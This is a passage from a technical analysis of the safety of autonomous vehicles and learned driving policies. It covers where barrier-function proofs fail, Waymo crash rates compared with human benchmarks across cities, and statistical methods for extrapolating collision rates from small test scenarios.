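Some of the failures were probably not collisions, because a car also failed if it left the road or ran out of time. The test could also make crashes multiply in heavy traffic, because a crashed car stayed in place for two seconds and any car that hit it failed too.

The barrier conditions seem to account for much of the system's success. When Ahmad and colleagues randomly switched off the conditions that keep cars within the road boundaries, success fell from 97% to 80% at the intersection and from 99% to 60% at the roundabout. Replacing the low-level controller with one that had no barrier conditions cut success to 14% or less in every scenario. But the tests covered only a twofold range of traffic, centred on the training level, so they give little evidence of how a policy would cope with many times more cars.

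### Where the proof fails on public roads

The proof assumes that every agent follows the same rule. A barrier function that GCBF+'s developers borrowed for comparison shows how much depends on this. For two vehicles heading straight at each other, with a gap $g$ and a closing speed $c$, it amounts to

$$h = \sqrt{4ag} - c.$$

The 4 comes from assuming that *both* vehicles brake at rate $a$. With a gap of 40 metres and braking of 5 m/s², each can travel at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and still stop in time. If only one brakes, they collide after about 1.7 seconds.

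In a 2023 experiment, Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence with a hand-made barrier function in which each agent assumed that its neighbours would head for their goals without avoiding anyone. In fact, the neighbours were also taking evasive action. The share of agents that collided rose from 5.5% with 16 agents to 45% with 128. If the area stayed the same, having more agents to hit would alone have raised it to about 38%, so most of the increase could have happened without the controller getting worse. When a central computer chose all the actions together, no agents collided at any of these group sizes, but with 128 agents it took 0.244 seconds to plan each 0.03-second step, which is too slow for real use.

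Human drivers have not agreed to any such rule. A car could treat them all as obstacles that will never give way, but then it would often be too cautious to merge. If it expects them to cooperate, it runs the same risk as a self-play policy among unfamiliar drivers. There is some evidence that GCBF+ stays safe around outsiders. Its developers flew a small group of real drones while a person moved another drone among them on a tripod, and none collided. But a few drones around one outsider is very different from a city street, where most of the traffic would be outsiders.

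The proof also requires the learned barrier function to satisfy its conditions in every situation, not just those in the training data. Qin and colleagues say their agents were not completely safe mainly because the conditions were violated in new situations. Small error rates matter more as the number of agents grows. If each agent breaks the conditions in 0.1% of runs, independently of the others, at least one agent does so in 0.8% of runs with 8 agents and in 64% of runs with 1,024. Checking a trained network in every possible situation is an NP-complete problem, which means no fast general method is known. This difficulty would remain even if every car on the road used the same software.

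Finally, a safe action must exist within the vehicle's physical limits. The original GCBF often labelled a situation as safe when an agent was clear of others but moving too fast to stop. GCBF+ labels a situation as safe only if the agent also avoids collisions over a short simulated future, usually 32 steps, or about one second. When Zhang and colleagues cut this to 4 steps, more agents collided. The car in the braking example needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so it would need a longer simulation.

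On a dry road with a clear view, a car can usually keep enough distance to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead of the car, $h$ is already −5 metres when the pedestrian becomes visible, and braking alone cannot prevent a collision. Ice has a similar effect because it lengthens the stopping distance. If the barrier function still assumes braking of 5 m/s² when the road allows only 2.5, a car at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 metres appears to have 5 metres to spare but is actually 5 metres short.

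Dense traffic can also leave a car with no safe action, even when every driver is competent. A car may need to brake for the queue ahead while a lorry follows too closely to stop behind it. The car could move over if the next lane were empty, but if that lane is full, every available action may break one of the barrier conditions. This risk depends on the number of vehicles immediately around the car, not the total in the city.

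## Do robotaxis lose their safety advantage in denser cities?

Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers, and there is no good evidence that this advantage shrinks in denser cities. An independent study found a smaller advantage in San Francisco, but most of the difference seems to come from the human crash rate used for comparison. A robotaxi also relies on maps, hand-written rules and remote staff, so its safety record is only indirect evidence about a learned driving policy.

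### Fifty million miles without a driver

The independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excluded interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

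The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the overall result but not for each city. The city ranges below are based on their crash counts. Crash rates are per million miles.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
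| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, the same as Waymo, so the Austin result is too uncertain to be useful.

The human figures count vehicles in crashes that police recorded. Robotaxi companies had to report far more to the federal regulator, including light contact that no driver would call the police about. To make the counts comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They included an incident if their answer was "yes" or "maybe". Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe".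 Without those, Waymo's crash rate would be 88% below the human rate instead of 68%.

### Why the human rate looks so low in San Francisco

Waymo's crash rate was 42% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, while the human rate was 48% lower. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was therefore smaller in San Francisco, and the lower human rate accounts for about two-thirds of the difference, measured on a log scale. The rest comes from Waymo's higher crash rate, which could be chance. With 25 crashes in one city and 31 in the other, Waymo's true rate in San Francisco could be anywhere from 16% lower than in Phoenix to 2.4 times as high.

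People in San Francisco probably don't crash half as often as people in Phoenix. One problem is that Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County, but the human figures also include Oakland and other surrounding places. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Waymo employees, gives a human rate of 5.86 crashes per million miles for the county's surface streets in 2022. The IIHS figure for the wider area that year is 2.55. For Phoenix, the two methods give almost the same rate, 4.31 and 4.21.

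The gap between the cities nearly disappears when Waymo's crash rate is compared with the human crash rate for the whole county. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate is 73% below the county rate in San Francisco and 74% below it in Phoenix. The comparison is rough because the Waymo crashes span several years, while the human crashes are from 2022.

Missing crash reports are another problem. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) reports that some California police agencies send the state only some or none of their records of crashes without injuries. Arizona also requires reports of crashes that cause at least $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. In the IIHS data, 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco caused an injury or death, compared with 29% around Phoenix, which suggests that many minor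 crashes are missing from the California data.

If the San Francisco share were also 29%, the human rate there would be about 4.4, and Waymo's advantage would be 64%. This adjustment is probably too large, because a dense city has more collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which usually cause injuries. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller San Francisco advantage.

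The mileage estimates are uncertain too. Estimated human mileage rose 29% around San Francisco from 2023 to 2024 but fell 18% around Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. They found that these shifts made little difference to their overall conclusions, but the shifts do matter for a single city. Waymo's 2024 crash rate in San Francisco was 31% below the human rate for 2024 and 48% below the human rate for 2023.

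Police records are more complete for crashes that cause injuries. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 82% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 78% lower in Los Angeles and 76% lower in San Francisco. These figures are based on only seven, two and five Waymo crashes, respectively, but they show no sign of the large drop in Waymo's advantage that appears when minor crashes are included.

### Matching the places where the cars drive

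A county average can still be a poor match, because robotaxis go where passengers want to go. Chen and colleagues divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate the human crash rate in each. They then average these rates according to how much Waymo drives in each cell:

$$B = \frac{\sum_s m_s \lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}.$$

$\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate in cell $s$, $m_s$ is the number of miles Waymo drove there, and $B$ is the adjusted benchmark.

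Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 crashes per million miles in a quiet district and 10 in a busy one. If people do 70% of their driving in the quiet district, the city average is 5.8. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving in the busy district should be compared with a human rate of 8.2. Against the city average, its cars would appear to crash 41% more often than human drivers even if they were as safe on every street.

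Using 21.9 million Waymo miles, Chen and colleagues found that this adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 in San Francisco, from 4.31 to 4.91 in Phoenix, and by 21% in Los Angeles. The adjustment does not always favour Waymo. It raised the human rate of serious-injury crashes by 47% in San Francisco but lowered it by 1% in Los Angeles.

Compared with these adjusted rates, Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study is 81% lower in San Francisco and 78% lower in Phoenix. The adjustment turns the denser city's apparent disadvantage into a small advantage, although the difference between the two cities is well within the uncertainty.

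Chen and colleagues also adjusted for time of day, but only in San Francisco, where they had suitable traffic data from 2016. Waymo did 40.5% of its driving there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for traffic as a whole. The human crash rate in those hours was 25% above average, so the adjustment raised the benchmark by 7%. The human rate was lowest in the morning commute, at 34% below average, so the adjustment doesn't simply correct for heavy traffic. Some of the extra danger at night probably comes from darkness, alcohol and higher speeds.

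Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with a below-average crash rate. It later expanded into the busier northeast of the city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, reports that this raised the expected human crash rate from below the county average to more than 30% above it.

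Over roughly the same period, Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco fell from 2.44 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024, according to the IIHS data. The rates are based on only 6 crashes in 2023 and 19 in 2024, so the fall could be due to chance, and Waymo's software updates could also have contributed. But the crash rate did not obviously rise as Waymo moved into busier streets.

### Waymo's own figures through June 2026

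Waymo publishes a larger but less independent set of results. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its safety data page compares their crash rates with human rates that Waymo has adjusted for location. Each cell below gives Waymo's crash rate per million miles, then the human rate.

| Area | Any injury | Any airbag deployed | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
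| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 (−71%) | 0.30 / 1.32 (−77%) | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 (−90%) | 0.32 / 1.93 (−84%) | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 (−65%) | 0.28 / 1.23 (−77%) | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 (−84%) | 0.24 / 2.32 (−90%) | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 (−87%) | 0.23 / 2.77 (−92%) | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 (−82%) | 0.29 / 1.61 (−82%) | 0.01 / 0.21 |

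San Francisco now has the largest reduction in injury crashes, but in the IIHS study it had the smallest reduction of the three cities with useful data. Waymo's injury rate differs by a factor of less than 1.7 between the safest and most dangerous areas, while the human rate differs by a factor of 3.4, so most of the variation in Waymo's advantage comes from differences in the human rate. Atlanta is much less dense than San Francisco but has a similar human injury rate, so a high human injury rate is not a reliable sign of density.

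The human injury rate for San Francisco is about five times the IIHS figure of 1.28. Waymo adds the 32% of injury crashes that national estimates suggest people never report, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. The location adjustment multiplied it by another 1.4 in 2024. The remaining factor of about 2.6 is close to the 2.3-fold difference between the county and the wider urban area in the figures for all police-reported crashes.

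Crashes in which an airbag deploys are probably the best measure for comparing cities, because Waymo doesn't adjust them for underreporting and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's rate for these crashes was about 4% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, while the rate for human drivers was 46% higher. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to compare by city, since Waymo's figures imply only about three in total.

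*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, below the current 0.67. The earlier rate is unstable because it is based on about three crashes in 7.1 million miles, so the increase does not show that Waymo's cars became more dangerous as the fleet grew.

### Applying the three tests

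Waymo's absolute crash rate may be slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. It was 42% higher in the IIHS study. In Waymo's newer data, it was about 20% higher for injury crashes and 4% higher for airbag crashes. Each of these differences could be due to chance.

The exposure test requires the traffic density on the streets where Waymo drove, which neither IIHS nor Waymo reports. If traffic on those streets were twice as dense in San Francisco as in Phoenix, a 42% rise in crashes would give an exponent $b$ of about 0.5, and if it were 1.5 times as dense, about 0.86. The exponent would exceed 1 only if traffic were less than 42% denser in San Francisco. The two cities also differ in speed, hills and junctions, so knowing $b$ exactly would still not isolate the effect of traffic.

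The comparison with human drivers depends on the benchmark. Waymo's advantage shrinks in San Francisco if the human figures cover the wider urban area, stays about the same if they cover the county, and grows slightly if they are weighted by where Waymo drives. The narrower benchmarks match Waymo's driving better. Waymo employees developed them, but the crash and mileage data are public, so others can check the calculation.

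### Junctions, slow streets and darkness

The two data sets give some evidence about where robotaxis do well, although neither gives crash rates by road type within a city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of T-bone and angled collisions, which mostly happen at junctions, was 61% below the human rate. Its rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

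Waymo's figures show the same pattern for injury crashes. Its cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would expect from human drivers, and 88 rear-end collisions, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end collisions now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Dense traffic puts more vehicles behind a robotaxi, and the robotaxi has little control over whether they stop in time.

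*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes instead of their rates, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Jang used a language model to classify federal crash reports on driverless vehicles. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of the driverless vehicles' crashes, less than half the share among human drivers. But this finding depends partly on the model's classifications. The difference disappeared when Jang instead counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as this type and matched the human data to the robotaxis' operating conditions.

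An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang discusses, found that automated vehicles had about twice the odds of an accident that human-driven vehicles had when turning, and five times the odds at dawn or dusk. That study included driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for robotaxis.

Street speeds complicate comparisons between cities. About 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. Collisions on slow streets tend to be milder, and the IIHS researchers had to decide which were serious enough to count. However, trivial impacts do not seem to make up a much larger share of Waymo's crashes in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that 43% of its reported crashes there changed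 neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph, compared with 39% in Phoenix.

It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human drivers' crashes, but Waymo also drives more at night. Without separate mileage for light and dark conditions, we can't tell whether night driving is riskier for Waymo's cars.

These comparisons leave out freeways, although the steepest rises in human crashes with density were on American freeways. Waymo researchers have produced separate human benchmarks for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues), but Waymo considers its own freeway mileage too small for a comparison.

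### Disputes over the comparison

One objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating those rates does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used a stricter comparison group of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. The study did not address alcohol or distraction separately, and its combined results don't show whether the advantage varies by city.

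The crash descriptions are also open to dispute because the companies write them. Other data indicated that the automated vehicle had struck someone or something in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions. The descriptions also often omitted police involvement.

Jang's method classed 26.8% of incidents as possibly reportable in a sample like the one IIHS used, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's crash count rose in the same proportion, its overall advantage over the IIHS human benchmark would fall from 68% to about 61%. The San Francisco result depends more on which incidents count as reportable, because another 14 crashes there would erase Waymo's advantage, compared with about 100 in Phoenix.

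Empty cars make robotaxis look better in injury comparisons because there is nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes an injury. But they can't explain the reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag, which is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

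Teoh and colleagues also warn that robotaxis could reduce or reverse their public benefit by adding traffic. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. But this argument leaves out the risk that extra vehicles create for other drivers. That risk matters most on busy streets, where the California insurance data suggest that each additional driver is especially costly.

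### Other robotaxi companies

No comparable city-by-city record exists for other operators, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 possibly reportable crashes in driverless operation, 32 of them in San Francisco. Waymo had 25 there, but without Cruise's mileage, the counts can't show which company was safer.

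The types of crashes did differ, with T-bone collisions making up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. The IIHS researchers judged that the robotaxi was or might have been the main cause in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. Some of these differences may reflect Cruise's concentration in San Francisco, and the numbers are small. Two minor sideswipes in 2023 each involved two Cruise cars, so vehicles running the same company's software can still collide.

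### How much credit belongs to the learned policy?

Crash records don't show which part of a robotaxi's system produced a decision. A learned component may predict that a pedestrian will cross, while a hand-written rule limits the car's speed and a map marks the crosswalk. In an unusual situation, the car can also request information from a remote worker. Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, though the school-bus violations show that remote help can also introduce mistakes. A policy tested alone in a simulator has no such support.

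The company also chooses when its cars are ready for a new area. Waymo tests each software version before release, began in easier parts of San Francisco, and stops service in severe fog or rain. If it enters dense districts only after its system can handle them, its crash rate may stay level even if the previous year's software would have failed there. The road data therefore show how safely a company expanded, not how an unchanged policy would perform as traffic grew denser.

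A better test would compare crashes under the same software version on the same streets in light and heavy traffic. Waymo's cars already track the vehicles around them, so the company could group its miles by the number of nearby vehicles and publish a crash rate for each group. Human mileage data don't include the number of nearby vehicles, but Waymo wouldn't need a human benchmark to measure how its own crash rate changes with density.

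## How far can results from small scenarios be extrapolated?

Small tests can predict a policy's collision rate in deployment if they include the same kinds of scenes, the collision rate in each kind stays the same, and researchers know how common each kind is. Denser traffic can break all three conditions. Even when the conditions hold, a small test with no collisions is consistent with a wide range of collision rates, because collisions are rare.

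### The same policy in a different mix of scenes

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the failure rate in deployment as a sum over scene types:

$$R = \sum_i f_i\, r_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of deployment scenes of type $i$, and $r_i$ is the policy's collision rate in those scenes. Suppose a policy collides in 0.2% of sparse scenes and 2% of interactive ones.

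| Mix of scenes | From sparse scenes | From interactive scenes | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sparse, 5% interactive | 0.19% | 0.10% | 0.29% |
| 60% sparse, 40% interactive | 0.12% | 0.80% | 0.92% |

The overall rate triples even though the policy hasn't changed. Test sets can also overstate the collision rate in deployment. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how designers often include extra dangerous scenes on purpose. If half the test scenes were interactive, this policy would collide in 1.1% of all test scenes, nearly four times its rate in the first mix. Reweighting corrects for this by weighting the collision rate for each type of scene by its share in deployment instead of its share in the test set.

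Reweighting can work well when the two mixes of scenes are similar. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one week of real road tests to estimate how often a car would drive uncomfortably in two later weeks. After reweighting, the estimates were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the measured values. The software version didn't change between weeks, and the method used the actual mix of scenes in the later weeks rather than a forecast.

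Extrapolating to a new place is harder than extrapolating to a new week. A classifier that used scenes to tell two weeks apart was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, but it could tell two regions apart 66.5% of the time. In a synthetic test, Lu and colleagues' method treated a shift that a classifier could detect with 64.9% accuracy as too large for a local correction. The method's small errors were for uncomfortable driving, which is much more common than collisions, so they don't show that it could predict crash rates.

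Robotaxi crash reports show how large the error can be when one city's crash rate is applied to another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 134 reported crashes in an estimated 46.6 million driverless miles in Phoenix and 254 in 36.4 million in San Francisco. At the Phoenix rate, San Francisco would have had about 105 crashes, fewer than half the number reported. These counts include very minor contacts, so the error could be different for serious crashes.

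### What reweighting misses

A test provides no collision rate for a type of scene it doesn't contain, so reweighting the scenes it does contain can't account for the missing type. Suppose the test had no scenes with emergency vehicles, but such scenes make up 1% of deployment and the policy collides in 20% of them. They would raise the overall collision rate in the first mix from 0.29% to about 0.49%.

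The rate within a scene type can also change when other drivers behave differently. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy, for example, caused far more collisions when it drove among IDM cars than among copies of itself in the same interactive scenes. Similarly, drivers who learn that a robotaxi always yields may start cutting in front of it. If that raised the rate in interactive scenes from 2% to 3%, the rate for the second mix would be 1.32% instead of the forecast 0.92%.

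Broad scene types can hide the effect of density. A left turn across 20 cars offers more chances to collide than one across 5, so "left turn" has no single collision rate. Researchers can define narrower types. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) kept a separate failure record for each combination of conditions and found weaknesses in an object detector that a single pooled rate had hidden. But each narrower type has less data. If rain, wind and time of day have two values each, there are eight combinations, and 1,000 runs spread evenly give 125 for each.

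### What zero collisions can rule out

If a policy collides in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, it has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ runs without a collision. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. The true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 collision-free runs, and as high as 2.4% after 125.

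The next table shows how many collision-free runs it takes to rule out various collision rates. The distances assume nine-second runs at 30 km/h, or 75 metres each.

| Rate to rule out | Collision-free runs | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 3,000 | 225 km |
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 300,000 | 22,500 km |
| 1 in 1 million runs | 3 million | 225,000 km |
| 1 per 800,000 km | 32 million | 2.4 million km |

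The last row uses the rate of police-reported human crashes across the United States that Cornelisse and colleagues cite.

A policy with a true collision rate of one per million runs would probably fail such a test, because it has a 95% chance of at least one collision in 3 million runs. To have a 90% chance of completing those runs without a collision, it would need a true rate of about one per 28 million. Measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate accurate to within about 20% needs roughly 100 collisions, which would take 100 million runs at a rate of one per million.

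Extrapolating to denser traffic multiplies the uncertainty. Suppose a policy completes 1,000 runs without a collision in scenes of 5 vehicles, and researchers want to know its collision rate with 50 vehicles in the same area. The ego vehicle would have 49 others to hit instead of 4. Under the pair-counting model, if the collision rate could be as high as 0.3% in the small scene, it could be as high as 3.6% in the large one, even if the policy drives no worse there.

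Short runs can miss collisions that develop slowly, no matter how many runs there are. Each run starts from a position that a human driver reached safely, so the policy's mistakes have little time to create a dangerous situation. If a mistake takes 15 seconds to lead to a collision, a nine-second run will end before the collision happens.

Runs that resemble one another also provide less information than their number suggests. If each scene produces $m$ runs whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth only about

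$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, generated 188 dangerous scenarios from 53 recorded scenes. If a planner passed all 188 and they were independent, the upper bound on its collision rate would be 1.6%. If scenarios from the same recording always had the same outcome, there would be only 53 independent tests and the bound would be 5.5%.

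### Making dangerous events more common

Several methods are designed to get more information from fewer runs. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found that all of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road tests.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in simulation and then gives each one less weight:

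$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i.$$

$P(x_i)$ is the probability of run $x_i$ in ordinary traffic, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the altered simulator, and $c_i$ is 1 if the policy collides and 0 otherwise. Suppose another car runs a red light in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. Each of these runs gets a weight of $P(x_i)/q(x_i) = 0.001$. If 1,000 of 10,000 simulated runs include a red-light runner and the policy collides with it in half of them, the 500 collisions count as 0.5 of a collision. The estimated collision rate is therefore 1 in 20,000 runs. Ordinary simulation would need millions of runs to measure that rate well.

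Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, apply this to whole trips through simulated traffic. At each critical moment, the simulator selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves more likely, while the others drive normally. It identifies dangerous moves using a model of a human driver in place of the system under test.

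The same researchers tested the Autoware driving system in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). From about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, they estimated that it crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator's human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. However, the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make errors to fit real crash statistics, which makes the match weaker evidence that the simulator is realistic. They also had no real data to check the simulator's traffic density against.

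The Autoware result doesn't show how accurate the method would be for a much safer system, because a crash every 330 miles is frequent enough to measure without importance sampling. Altering one vehicle at a time may also miss dangers that are typical of dense traffic, such as a car cutting in while a lorry follows too closely. The simulator can still produce such combinations, but the second vehicle's dangerous behaviour remains as rare as in ordinary traffic.

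The long simulated trips uncovered a fault that testers could easily miss in a short, scripted scene. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

Importance sampling is easier to check when the true answer is known. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests a new version against independent estimates of the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The method covers only rare events caused by randomness in an agent's own actions, so it would not cover unusual behaviour by other drivers.

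Adversarial testing without such weights can find failures but can't estimate how common they are. After Theocharous and colleagues trained a planner called SparseDrive on their dangerous scenarios, its collision rate on a separate test fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. Another planner, UniAD, improved only modestly. The test deliberately puts other vehicles on a collision course, so 28.2% doesn't predict SparseDrive's collision rate on ordinary roads. Estimating that rate from the test would require knowing how often each of these situations occurs.

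### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes. Extreme-value models fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of collision. A common measure of closeness is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. For encounters closer than a threshold of $u$ seconds, the usual model gives

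$$P(\text{collision} \mid \text{close encounter}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the close encounters and $\xi$ the shape of the curve's tail.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested this at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction and compared the predicted number of crashes per year with police records for 2021–2023.

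| Method | Predictions inside the 95% range from police records |
|---|---|
| Learned traffic, separate fit for each hour | 5 of 5 |
| Learned traffic, one fit for all five hours | 3 of 5 |
| Rule-based traffic | 0 of 5 |
| Counting the learned traffic's crashes directly | 0 of 5 |

All five predictions fell inside their ranges, but this is less impressive because the ranges are wide. A junction with three recorded crashes in three years had a range of 0.21 to 2.92 crashes per year. A guess of 1.5 crashes per year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five ranges.

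Extrapolation from the combined fits can be fragile. At one junction, the fitted curve ended about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, so the model predicted no crashes, although police had recorded about two crashes in three years. Extrapolating directly from counts of simulated crashes was far less accurate. A single crash in five simulated hours scales up to 1,752 per year, and the prediction for another junction was 47,304 per year.

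The Leeds forecasts also treated every hour of the year like the weekday morning peak. The simulated drivers imitated humans, so the study doesn't show that the method works for a learned driving policy. Extreme-value models assume that near misses and crashes come from the same process, which may not hold for a learned policy. If a scene is so crowded that the policy's list of neighbours omits a car, the policy may drive straight into that car with no pattern of near misses beforehand.

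*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes extreme-value models that other researchers fitted to near-miss data from real automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Fitting such models to data from light traffic and checking their forecasts against crashes in heavy traffic would test extrapolation more directly.

### Has the test covered enough kinds of scene?

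Coverage measures are meant to show whether a test has left out important situations. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) grouped recorded motorway scenes into categories and calculated how many scenes a dataset needs to include every category. This is the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to complete a set. If all categories are equally common, it takes about 29 draws on average to collect 10 of them and about 519 to collect 100. Finer categories therefore need much more data, a trade-off that Roßberg and colleagues examined using the recordings.

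The method also allows for a category of scene that nobody has seen, but researchers must assume how common it is. If it makes up 0.1% of traffic, they need about 3,000 independent scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is the same calculation as for zero collisions, with a new type of scene in place of a collision.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that there is no single best definition of coverage. Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage doesn't provide a failure rate, and testing every category equally doesn't always find more dangerous faults than random driving. In their model, with 50 categories and one fault confined to a single category, equal testing works better than random driving if that category makes up less than 2% of real driving, and worse if it makes up more.

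Another approach estimates how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If eight failure types appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, the next run has about a 0.8% chance of revealing a new type.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of unknown unknowns that remains valid even if testers check it after every run and stop when they like the result. On records of language-model coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound that allowed for repeated checks. The method assumes that test cases are drawn independently from the tasks the system will face in deployment, though an extension allows for known differences between testing and deployment.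 Runs in light traffic don't meet that assumption for heavy traffic, and the extension can't account for situations that never occur in the small scenarios.

### An experiment that would measure the error

A direct test would train and calibrate a policy in small scenes, publish a forecast for larger ones, and only then run them. For example:

1. Train a policy with 4 to 10 vehicles at junctions of a fixed size. Repeat the training five times from different random starting points, because one policy may turn out better than another by chance. Then freeze all five policies.
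2. Run each policy 20,000 times with 10 vehicles, for 60 seconds at a time and from a different starting scene each time. Use traffic that the policy didn't train with. Record every encounter, its type and whether it ended in a collision.
3. Put a rule-based planner in the ego vehicle and run it with 20, 30 and 40 vehicles to estimate how many encounters of each type occur. This provides the frequencies without revealing how the learned policy performs.
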